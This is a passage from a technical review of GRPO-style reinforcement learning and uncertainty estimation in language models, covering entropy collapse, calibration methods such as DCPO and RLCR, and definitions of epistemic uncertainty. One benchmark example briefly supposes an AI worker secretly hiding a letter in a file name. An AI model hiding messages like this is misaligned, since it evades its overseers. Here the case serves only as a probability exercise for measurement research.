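Most of the studies below use the GRPO algorithm, which repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of attempts, often eight, at the same problem.
2. Check each final answer and give it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compute each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lower it in the others.

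If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Clipping* also stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, usually 20%, on one batch.

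The advantage depends only on the rewards, so a right answer the model barely found gets the same advantage as one it gives almost every time (Ke, Zhou and Wu, 2026, *SCARL*). As with preference training, the reward does not train the model to match its probabilities to its chance of being right.

### Why entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain the fall using the formula for entropy. Let z be a token's raw score and π its probability. If the scores change by small amounts Δz, each probability changes by about π × (Δz − average Δz). Substituting this into −Σ π ln π gives

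change in entropy ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's distribution. It is positive when the scores of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. In basic policy-gradient training, a token's score changes by ηπA, where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage, so

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(ln π, πA)

Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%. Raising the more likely token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy from 0.47 to 0.44 bits, while raising the less likely token's score by 0.1 increases it to 0.50 bits. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards an already likely token or penalises an already unlikely one.

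Most updates are of this kind because models usually give higher probability to answers that turn out to be right. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier problems. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up the estimated effects of individual tokens on entropy in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, most strongly in the first 50 steps, when entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero.

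The derivation treats every score as a separate parameter, but a network's scores all depend on shared weights. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) tested the first formula on real checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 comparisons between successive checkpoints, and it was usually close on the size. The test used measured changes in scores, so it supports the link from scores to entropy but not the link from advantages to scores.

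### Whether training must end with one answer

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that without an entropy term, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution, including both the reasoning and the answer. Their proof shows only that such a model is one of the optimal ones. If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that gives each of them 50% also earns the full reward of 1, so maximizing the reward doesn't require collapse onto one solution.

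Training can still favour one correct solution on the way to the optimum. Suppose a model produces correct solution A 60% of the time, correct solution B 20% of the time and an error 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2 before division by the standard deviation. The update multiplies this advantage by each solution's probability, which raises A's score by 0.12η and B's by only 0.04η. A's lead over B therefore grows because the model already produces A more often. The updates shrink as the errors disappear, so how much probability B keeps depends on the run. With the KL penalty described earlier, A and B would keep their starting ratio at the optimum, but Cui and colleagues set that penalty to zero by default.

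### Entropy is a poor proxy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. They fitted the relationship

accuracy = b − a × e^H

where H is policy entropy in nats and a and b are constants for each model and dataset. Since e^H is the branching factor, accuracy rises in a straight line as the branching factor falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when it reaches 1. From the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues caution that studies with other models and data have found different patterns.

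The formula describes runs without entropy control. With such control, accuracy can improve without a lasting drop in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. After an initial dip, entropy returned to around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run.

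Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and performance on several benchmarks. The last column uses *pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
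| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Even the sign of the correlation depends on the task and the measure. The strong correlation on LiveCodeBench is also hard to interpret, because entropy and programming skill could both have changed steadily over the run without either affecting the other.

### What the entropy coefficient did to confidence

Jin and colleagues then added α × entropy to the training objective and set α to −0.001, 0, 0.001 or 0.002. A negative α rewards the model for concentrating probability on fewer options. Across all four runs, the lower α was, the more entropy collapsed and the more overconfident the model became. Because they changed entropy deliberately, this is better evidence that entropy collapse causes overconfidence than a correlation would be.

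However, the result is less surprising given the measure of overconfidence, which compares the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. Entropy is the expected value of the negative log-probability, so a run with lower entropy will almost automatically score as more confident. The gap between right and wrong answers also narrowed, which is more informative. But log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the gap has to shrink as both averages approach zero, even if the ranking of answers stays the same.

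AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that AUROC steadily worsened during GRPO training while test accuracy improved. The loss of information about correctness therefore seems real in at least some runs.

### What the DCPO study found

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, and the model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. They also evaluated a range of existing models on two other competition sets, and all had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3. They tested those models as released, so this result doesn't show how GRPO affected their calibration.

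The study separates overconfidence from underconfidence using *positive calibration error* (PCE), which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Token probabilities | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
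| None | Stated in words | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
| GRPO | Stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated in words | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated in words | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

Under GRPO, ECE fell for both sources of confidence, and PCE rose for only one. Both sources became worse at ranking answers, with AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance, for stated confidence. Much of the drop in ECE probably came from higher accuracy, so someone who tracked only ECE would have wrongly credited it to better calibration.

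Some of the figures are inconsistent. By its formula, PCE is part of ECE and can't be larger, but in the second row PCE is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have divided by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers, in which case PCE could rise while total overconfidence fell. The confidence curve on AIME 2024 must also use a different confidence score from the table. With 42.5% accuracy, an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.55, but the study's table lists 0.37 for token probabilities.

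### The claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that when a model is overconfident, the same update can't improve both its accuracy and its calibration. They assume that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under that assumption, making right answers more likely raises average confidence, while reducing overconfidence requires lowering it, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

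The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it computes the calibration gradient. Suppose half of a model's attempts are right, with confidence 0.95, and half are wrong, with confidence 0.85. Average confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from wrong attempts to right ones, confidence rises to 0.91 and accuracy to 0.60, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. This kind of shift cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. Overconfidence gets worse only if training also raises the confidence of individual answers, an effect the proof leaves out.

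The experiments give the claim more support. RLCR, an earlier method, uses a single reward of correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO under the same kind of prompt. The gap is about two of the 30 problems, and the average drop in accuracy over five benchmarks was only 0.9 points.

DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization) gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness determines the advantage of the reasoning tokens only. The confidence tokens earn

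−|stated confidence − target|, with target = λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × own correctness

In the study's ablation, removing the separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. On MATH-500 and two AIME sets, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.95 after DCPO, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 after GRPO. On programming problems, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

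The absolute error in the confidence reward can still favour overstated confidence. If six of eight attempts pass and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. A model whose confidence can't distinguish its right attempts from its wrong ones gets the highest average reward by always stating 0.875, the more common target, though only 75% of its attempts are right. A squared error would instead favour the average target, 0.75.

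Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, criticise all methods that train a model to write its confidence as a number. They found that after GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, the numbers collapsed to a few values, which right and wrong answers shared. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary and uses the relative probability of one of them as the confidence. This value is continuous, and training can correct it directly with a squared error.

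A calibration reward may also fail to change a model's stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 steps of a lightly tuned run with an RLCR-style reward. ECE moved between 0.12 and 0.22, mostly because accuracy on the sampled problems varied.

### Entropy in passed and failed attempts

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR objectives and compared entropy during training with the resulting accuracy. Neither higher nor lower entropy consistently went with higher accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems, close to GRPO's 71.8%. Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy at the smaller size, while KL-Cov, which kept more entropy, did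 best at the larger size.

Each objective had only one run per size, and some of the benchmarks have just 30 or 40 problems, so some of the rankings may be due to chance. The GTPO result is harder to attribute to chance because MATH500 is larger.

To explain such results, Yu and colleagues separate entropy by whether the attempt passed. If p is the pass rate,

average token entropy = p × entropy in passed attempts + (1 − p) × entropy in failed attempts

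The example below shows how the same fall can have different causes.

| | Pass rate | Entropy, passed | Entropy, failed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fewer failures | 80% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Narrower successes | 50% | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The logged average would be the same for the last two rows, although only the second row shows the model solving more problems. Failed attempts had higher token entropy than successful ones in all the trained models. This held when Yu and colleagues compared passed and failed attempts at the same questions, although two of the 12 differences were not clearly distinguishable from zero. However, high entropy doesn't reliably identify failures. In *MGE-PO* (2026), low-entropy wrong answers made up 45.5% of all attempts before training and still made up 37.2% after GRPO.

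### Variety among correct solutions

Entropy in passed attempts also reflects both differences in wording and differences in method. Yu and colleagues therefore group the correct solutions with valid reasoning by strategy and compute the entropy over strategies, so rewording a solution doesn't change the result. The exponential of this entropy is the effective number of strategies. If a model solves a problem half the time by algebra and half by geometry, that number is 2. If the split shifts to 90/10, the number falls to 1.38, so the model has retained 69% of its variety.

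Every trained model lost some variety, retaining between 84% and 99.9% of it. GTPO retained the least at both model sizes. In the smaller model, GTPO training raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 48.6% to 61.0% but lowered pass@64 from 92.8% to 85.6%. Models that retained more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but there were only five or six models to compare at each size.

*BODHI* (2026) offers some independent support. It reports that RLVR reduced the variety of valid continuations as well as invalid ones. When the researchers blocked invalid moves in a maze, the RLVR model did worse than a model trained by distillation (learning from another model's outputs), even though the RLVR model had been better at avoiding invalid moves without the block.

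Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose *effective entropy*, which sums −π ln π over correct attempts only. It ignores variety among errors, but it also rises when the pass rate rises or when solutions get longer. If a correct solution averages 0.2 nats per token, its −ln π is about 100 nats at 500 tokens and 200 at 1,000, even if the method is the same. Fu and colleagues therefore counted strategies separately, using equal numbers of correct answers from each model. Training that rewarded effective entropy produced more distinct strategies than ordinary GRPO on problems both models solved.

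### How developers control entropy

The main methods change different parts of the training step.

| Method | Change to training |
|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Adds α × entropy to the objective |
| Adaptive bonus | Adds the bonus only when entropy is below a threshold |
| Clip-higher | Raises the upper clipping limit, for example from 20% to 28% |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | Block or penalise updates to tokens with high covariance |
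| OPEFO | Rescales updates so that those raising and lowering entropy balance |
| SCARL | Gives more weight to unlikely right answers and confident wrong ones |
| VEPO | Adds a bonus for effective entropy |

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune because a small one does nothing and a large one makes entropy rise rapidly. Clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping limit, works because that limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. Under a 20% limit, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2% on one batch, but a token at 90% would reach 100% before hitting the limit. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising the limit to 28% made entropy increase during training.

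OPEFO, from Xu and colleagues, reweights the updates in each batch so that the estimated effects of those that lower entropy and those that raise it are equal in size. For example, if the lowering effects add up to 3 and the raising effects to 1, it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so that both total 1.5.

Several of these methods also improve results. According to verl's *Recipe*, a user guide for a training library, KL-Cov raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8 to 52.2. Ke and colleagues found that adding SCARL to a GRPO variant raised average pass@32 from 67.1% to 69.5% and made confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But some other methods that adjust training based on confidence did no better than GRPO, so preserving or using uncertainty is not enough on its own to improve results.

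Entropy curves are comparable only between runs with the same training setup. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch speed up whatever change in entropy is already happening, and that less varied training problems lead to lower entropy. A model trained on about 600 problems nevertheless performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

### Telling useful learning from lost exploration

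| Pattern during training | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass rate rises, and variety among correct solutions is stable | Useful learning: the model makes fewer errors |
| Single-attempt accuracy and pass@k both rise on new problems | Useful learning, including problems it rarely or never solved before |
| Single-attempt accuracy rises, but pass@k and the number of strategies fall | Some lost exploration, despite better typical answers |
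| Entropy is near zero and accuracy has stalled on problems the model still fails | Lost exploration: it repeats the same failed attempts |
| Confidence rises on right and wrong answers, and AUROC falls | Confidence has become less informative, whatever happened to accuracy |
| Entropy changes while answers reach the length limit or lose their required format | Possible training failure |

The last pattern occurred when Yu and colleagues trained the larger model with Clip-Cov. Its MATH500 accuracy fell to almost zero within 400 steps, as its responses grew to the maximum length and stopped including a final answer in the required form.

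Pass@k is informative only if k is large enough and the problems leave room for the score to change. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which RLVR models scored higher than their base models with one attempt but lower with many. In contrast, Ke and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average pass@32 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 54.5% to 66.0%, and that coverage increased in all 32 of their runs with different methods and models. Lost exploration is therefore a risk to check for, but RLVR does not always cause it.

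RLVR can also do more than repeat the base model's best attempts. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to test whether a model could combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on new kinds of combination, but only if the model had first learned both component skills through SFT. A team can check whether low entropy reflects new ability by testing on combinations absent from the training data.

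Where entropy remains also matters. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that direct the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when models checked or corrected their work. A fall in entropy at these points is more worrying than the same fall in formatting.

### Why none of these measures isolates epistemic uncertainty

All of these measures come from one set of weights, so the decomposition counts any disagreement between attempts as aleatoric, even when the problem has only one right answer.

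Separating passed from failed attempts doesn't solve this. Suppose one model knows how to solve a problem but makes an arithmetic slip half the time, while another lacks a necessary theorem and guesses between two answers. Both have a pass rate of 50%, and both would be calibrated if they stated a confidence of 0.5. DCPO trains confidence towards the model's own success rate, so it can't distinguish these cases either. A model may also vary its strategy because it knows several correct methods, while being certain of the answer.

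As with DPO, measuring epistemic uncertainty would take several runs from separate SFT checkpoints. Because the wording of the reasoning would differ between RLVR runs, the team should compare the runs' distributions over final answers instead of over tokens.

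## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Researchers can't check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty directly, because there is no known true value to compare it with. They instead test whether it tracks the model's errors and whether it changes as it should when they change the training data. Both tests depend on what the estimate is supposed to measure, which researchers disagree about.

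### Conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) shows that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results. Suppose only two models of a yes/no question remain plausible, both equally likely, and one gives "yes" a probability of 1 while the other gives it 0. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain plausible, because only two are left.

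*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) uses the same case to criticise mutual information. It compares the case with complete ignorance, in which every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

| Plausible probabilities of "yes" | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
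|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Mutual information is more than three times as high in the first row, although that model has ruled out nearly everything. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. The numbers make sense as the amount of uncertainty that would be removed by finding out which model is right. Finding out would settle the question in the first row but leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, on average, in the second. A developer who reads mutual information as "how little the model knows" will still rank the two cases in the wrong order.

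They also object that mutual information can change even when the gap between the ensemble members' probabilities stays the same. For example, two members that assign 0.4 and 0.6 to "yes" have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that assign 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11 bits. Training that pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 can therefore raise mutual information without widening the gap between the members.

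Their third objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before any learning, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. Average member entropy avoids that result, but it is only the learner's current estimate of the true aleatoric uncertainty and can be too high or too low.

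Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may hardly differ in practice. The ICLR Blogposts article cites work by Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two in all twelve methods they tested. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a task meant for epistemic estimates.

### How the boundary moves

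If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain no matter how much data they add. That error is aleatoric if the term means error that more data can't remove, but epistemic if that term covers error that a more flexible model would remove. The same ambiguity arises when a mathematics problem is too hard for a small language model.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on context. When a user asks a chatbot about "this country" without having said which one, the chatbot can resolve the uncertainty by asking, even though it looks irreducible from the conversation so far. Reducibility also depends on what counts as "more data". A model could read a million more customer-service conversations without learning what "kichwa" means, but one dictionary entry would be enough. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, whom the article also cites, conclude that modellers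 label uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric according to whether they intend to reduce it.

### The case for a fixed setting

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be useful if the team fixes the setting first. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* says that the possible inputs and outputs, the class of models and the distribution of the data have to stay the same. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the two labels cover too many different quantities, and they offer a precise replacement that requires a loss function, a learning method and a rule for collecting data.

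The loss function determines the measure of uncertainty, which is the loss a model expects if it acts on its own beliefs. Squared error gives the variance, and log loss gives entropy. If U(n) is the uncertainty after n training examples, then

expected reduction from m more examples = U(n) − average of U(n + m)

where the average covers the datasets that the collection rule might produce. As m grows without limit, the expected reduction becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and whatever remains is irreducible.

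On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible part, and with little data it can be far off. Suppose we consider every possible bias of a coin equally plausible, then see one head. The probability of another head is now 2/3, predictive entropy is 0.92 bits and mutual information is 0.20 bits. Further flips will eventually remove all 0.92 bits if the coin has two heads, but will raise the entropy to 1 bit if it is fair. The estimate of 0.20 bits is a reasonable average over possible coins but wrong for both of these.

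Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. For example, a developer can estimate how far entropy on a set of questions will fall after fine-tuning on 5,000 more examples from one source, then train the model and check the estimate. But U measures the model's own beliefs, so it also falls when the model becomes overconfident. The researchers stress that only a comparison with outside evidence can show whether a prediction deserves trust.

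### Why entropy tracks error when one answer is right

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make that comparison by defining epistemic uncertainty as error. If a question has known answer shares, then

expected log loss = entropy of the true shares + KL divergence of the model from them

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the "true epistemic uncertainty". When only one answer is right, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the true epistemic uncertainty is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to that answer.

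In that case, high entropy guarantees some log loss. For a question with two options, an entropy of at least 0.47 bits means that neither option has a probability above 0.9, so the loss is at least 0.15 bits whichever is right. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a low loss, because the model may be confidently wrong, but the average loss limits how often this happens. If entropy is below 0.47 bits, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.9, and the loss is at least 3.32 bits when that answer is wrong. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 bits and 80% of answers are this confident. Then at most 0.5/(0.8 × 3.32), or 19%, of the confident answers can be wrong. If preference training raised the average loss to 1.5 bits, the limit would be 56%, so entropy would be a much weaker guide to correctness. This is consistent with the drop in semantic entropy's AUROC reported for aligned models.

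The argument extends to ensembles. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so high mutual information also implies error when one answer is right.

The guarantee fails when a question has several right answers. One question in Tomov and colleagues' data asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and the reference shares are 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that matches these shares has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no error. A model that gives Elsa 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits and an error of 1.29 bits. Entropy therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order. They prove that for any prediction, some true shares make it perfect and others make it badly wrong, so it is impossible to determine which is the case from a single model's output probabilities alone.

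They make a similar argument about ensembles. If three members are each certain of a different answer and the true shares of those answers are equal, mutual information is at its maximum but the pooled prediction is perfect. This example partly depends on how they define epistemic uncertainty. Each member is badly wrong, and someone who defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would say the ensemble has detected that error. But the example does show that mutual information can be high when the pooled prediction needs no correction.

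### Scores on questions with known answer shares

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues added answer shares to two existing datasets to create MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553). They estimated the shares by counting Wikipedia passages that connect each answer to the subject of the question, and used a language model to check that the passages state the fact. For a question about the components of the fire triangle, they found 32 passages for fuel, 31 for heat and 25 for oxygen. Counts from a second body of text gave similar shares.

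The study tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The score is the probability that, of two questions, an estimator ranks the one with the larger true error higher. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table averages the study's results over the three models, with base versions first and tuned versions second. TriviaQA is the test with one right answer per question.

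| Estimator | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.86, 0.78 | 0.65, 0.58 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.62, 0.57 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| SAR (gives relevant words more weight) | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.55 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.64, 0.58 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Linear probe | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.61, 0.59 |
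| Small neural-network probe | 0.71, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.57 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.51, 0.50 |

Mutual information was among the best estimators on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA*. The three models in its ensemble came from different developers, so the failure can't be due to shared pretrained weights, the usual weakness of LoRA ensembles. Iterative prompting did little better, although it was designed for questions with several answers. Many estimators scored below 0.5 on the questions with the widest spread of answers. A good prediction for these questions has to spread probability across several answers, so high entropy becomes a sign of accuracy.

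The reference shares are the weakest part of the test. A model that always names heat as a component of the fire triangle is answering correctly, but the test would assign it high epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the text frequencies used as reference shares if given unlimited data. Scores for tuned models are especially hard to interpret because developers often want these models to settle on one valid answer.

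### Several valid answers and unclear questions

"Ambiguity" can mean that a clear question has several right answers or that the question itself is unclear. Goloburda and colleagues separate the two in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), using 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models.

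Their main score, the *prediction rejection ratio*, measures how much accuracy improves when the most uncertain answers are discarded first. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding every wrong answer first. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Measure | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
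| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

On average, all 16 measures did worse in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several valid answers, the estimates are too high. A model that has learned four equally good answers may give each a probability of 25%, which looks like 2 bits of uncertainty. The estimates are too low for unclear questions, because the models almost never asked for clarification. They consistently answered one interpretation, so their estimated uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

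No single threshold can correct errors in opposite directions. If training makes a model settle on one reading of unclear questions, its uncertainty on them will fall, and a developer could mistake this for learning even though the model has learned nothing about what users mean.

Contrary to this pattern, four of the 16 measures for Llama-3.1-8B and seven for Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly better when questions had several valid answers than when they had one. The questions were also all short, factual and in English. A limited test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same overall decline.

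Knowing which questions are ambiguous should therefore help to predict errors. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions and used separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear ones. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.76. TriviaQA has no ambiguity labels, so the researchers generated them with a language model. Using those labels instead of the classifier's predictions raised the ratio only to 0.67, so the classifier may have detected other signs of error as well. TriviaQA is a standard test for questions with one right answer, but about 16% of its questions turned out to be ambiguous.

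### Exact probabilities in ProbabilityBench

Annotators and text counts give only estimates of the true answer shares. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates each answer from invented rules, which the researchers use to calculate its exact probability. A model reads a short memo and estimates the probability that a paper is accepted, that a company defaults, or that an AI worker has hidden a letter in a file name. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, so the same text can come with different outcomes.

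The file-name case shows how. The worker hides the letter half the time. If it does, the letter at a certain position is sure to fall within the range that the memo gives for the secret. If it doesn't, a random letter falls in a range of m letters with probability m/26. When the letter is in the range, the probability that the worker hid it is therefore

½ / (½ + ½ × m/26) = 26/(26 + m)

which is 0.96 if the memo reveals the exact letter and 0.76 if it narrows it down to eight.

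Dai and colleagues showed sixteen models 25 memos with known outcomes, then scored the models' probabilities by KL divergence from the truth. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the other two tasks. More examples did not always help. As the number rose from 0 to 50 on peer review, average error fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a model designed for decision tasks, but rose from 0.199 to 0.411 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These examples were in the prompt rather than in fine-tuning data, but the result is a reason not to assume that additional data will bring a model closer to the truth.

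Researchers can also use exact probabilities to test calibration metrics. Dai and colleagues measured calibration within subgroups and found a positive error even for the true probabilities, at every sample size they tried. ECE has the same bias. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8, chance alone will make their accuracy differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. Two checkpoints whose ECEs differ by 0.03 may therefore be equally well calibrated.

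Repeated labels are a limited substitute for exact probabilities. With two answers per question, the observed share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, even if the true share is 50% for every question. When cases in the benchmark had only a few labels each, a model could fit the observed shares well and still be far from the true probabilities. The gap narrowed as the number of labels grew.

The memos use fixed templates, so good results may not carry over to ordinary prose. Dai and colleagues also did not test ensembles. A team could test one by checking whether its mutual information is higher on the memos where its error is larger.

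### How disagreement can vanish as models grow

Such a check matters because mutual information can fall for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, considers an ensemble in which each member is the average of a group of models. As the groups get larger, each average gets closer to the average over all possible models, so the averages come to agree even if the models within each group still disagree.

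Suppose half of all trained models are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no". The table shows the expected result for a very large ensemble in which each member averages a random group of these models.

| Models averaged in each member | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

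The first and last rows reflect the same knowledge, but the decomposition labels nearly all the uncertainty in the last row aleatoric. The missing disagreement is inside the individual members, where the formula can't measure it.

Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers. Sorting the same trained models into larger groups lowered mutual information and made it slightly less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. A team could cause the same drop by averaging the predictions of several checkpoints within each ensemble member.

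More importantly, Kirsch suggests that a single large network may behave like an ensemble, because its wide layers average over many internal units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network, and they disagreed about as much as a separately trained ensemble. This is suggestive, but the extraction procedure favoured differences between the smaller networks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. Kirsch presents this averaging as a hypothesis, and there are other explanations for the fall in mutual information. For instance, extremely wide networks can, in theory, learn the same function from any random start.

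None of these experiments used language models. Separately trained language models disagree less as they get larger, but larger models have also learned more, so that trend alone can't confirm the hypothesis. Anyone comparing mutual information between models of different sizes therefore also needs evidence that errors fell. Testing how well the models detect unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because detection improved slightly in the widest digit networks even as their disagreement shrank.

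### Validating the estimates for one checkpoint

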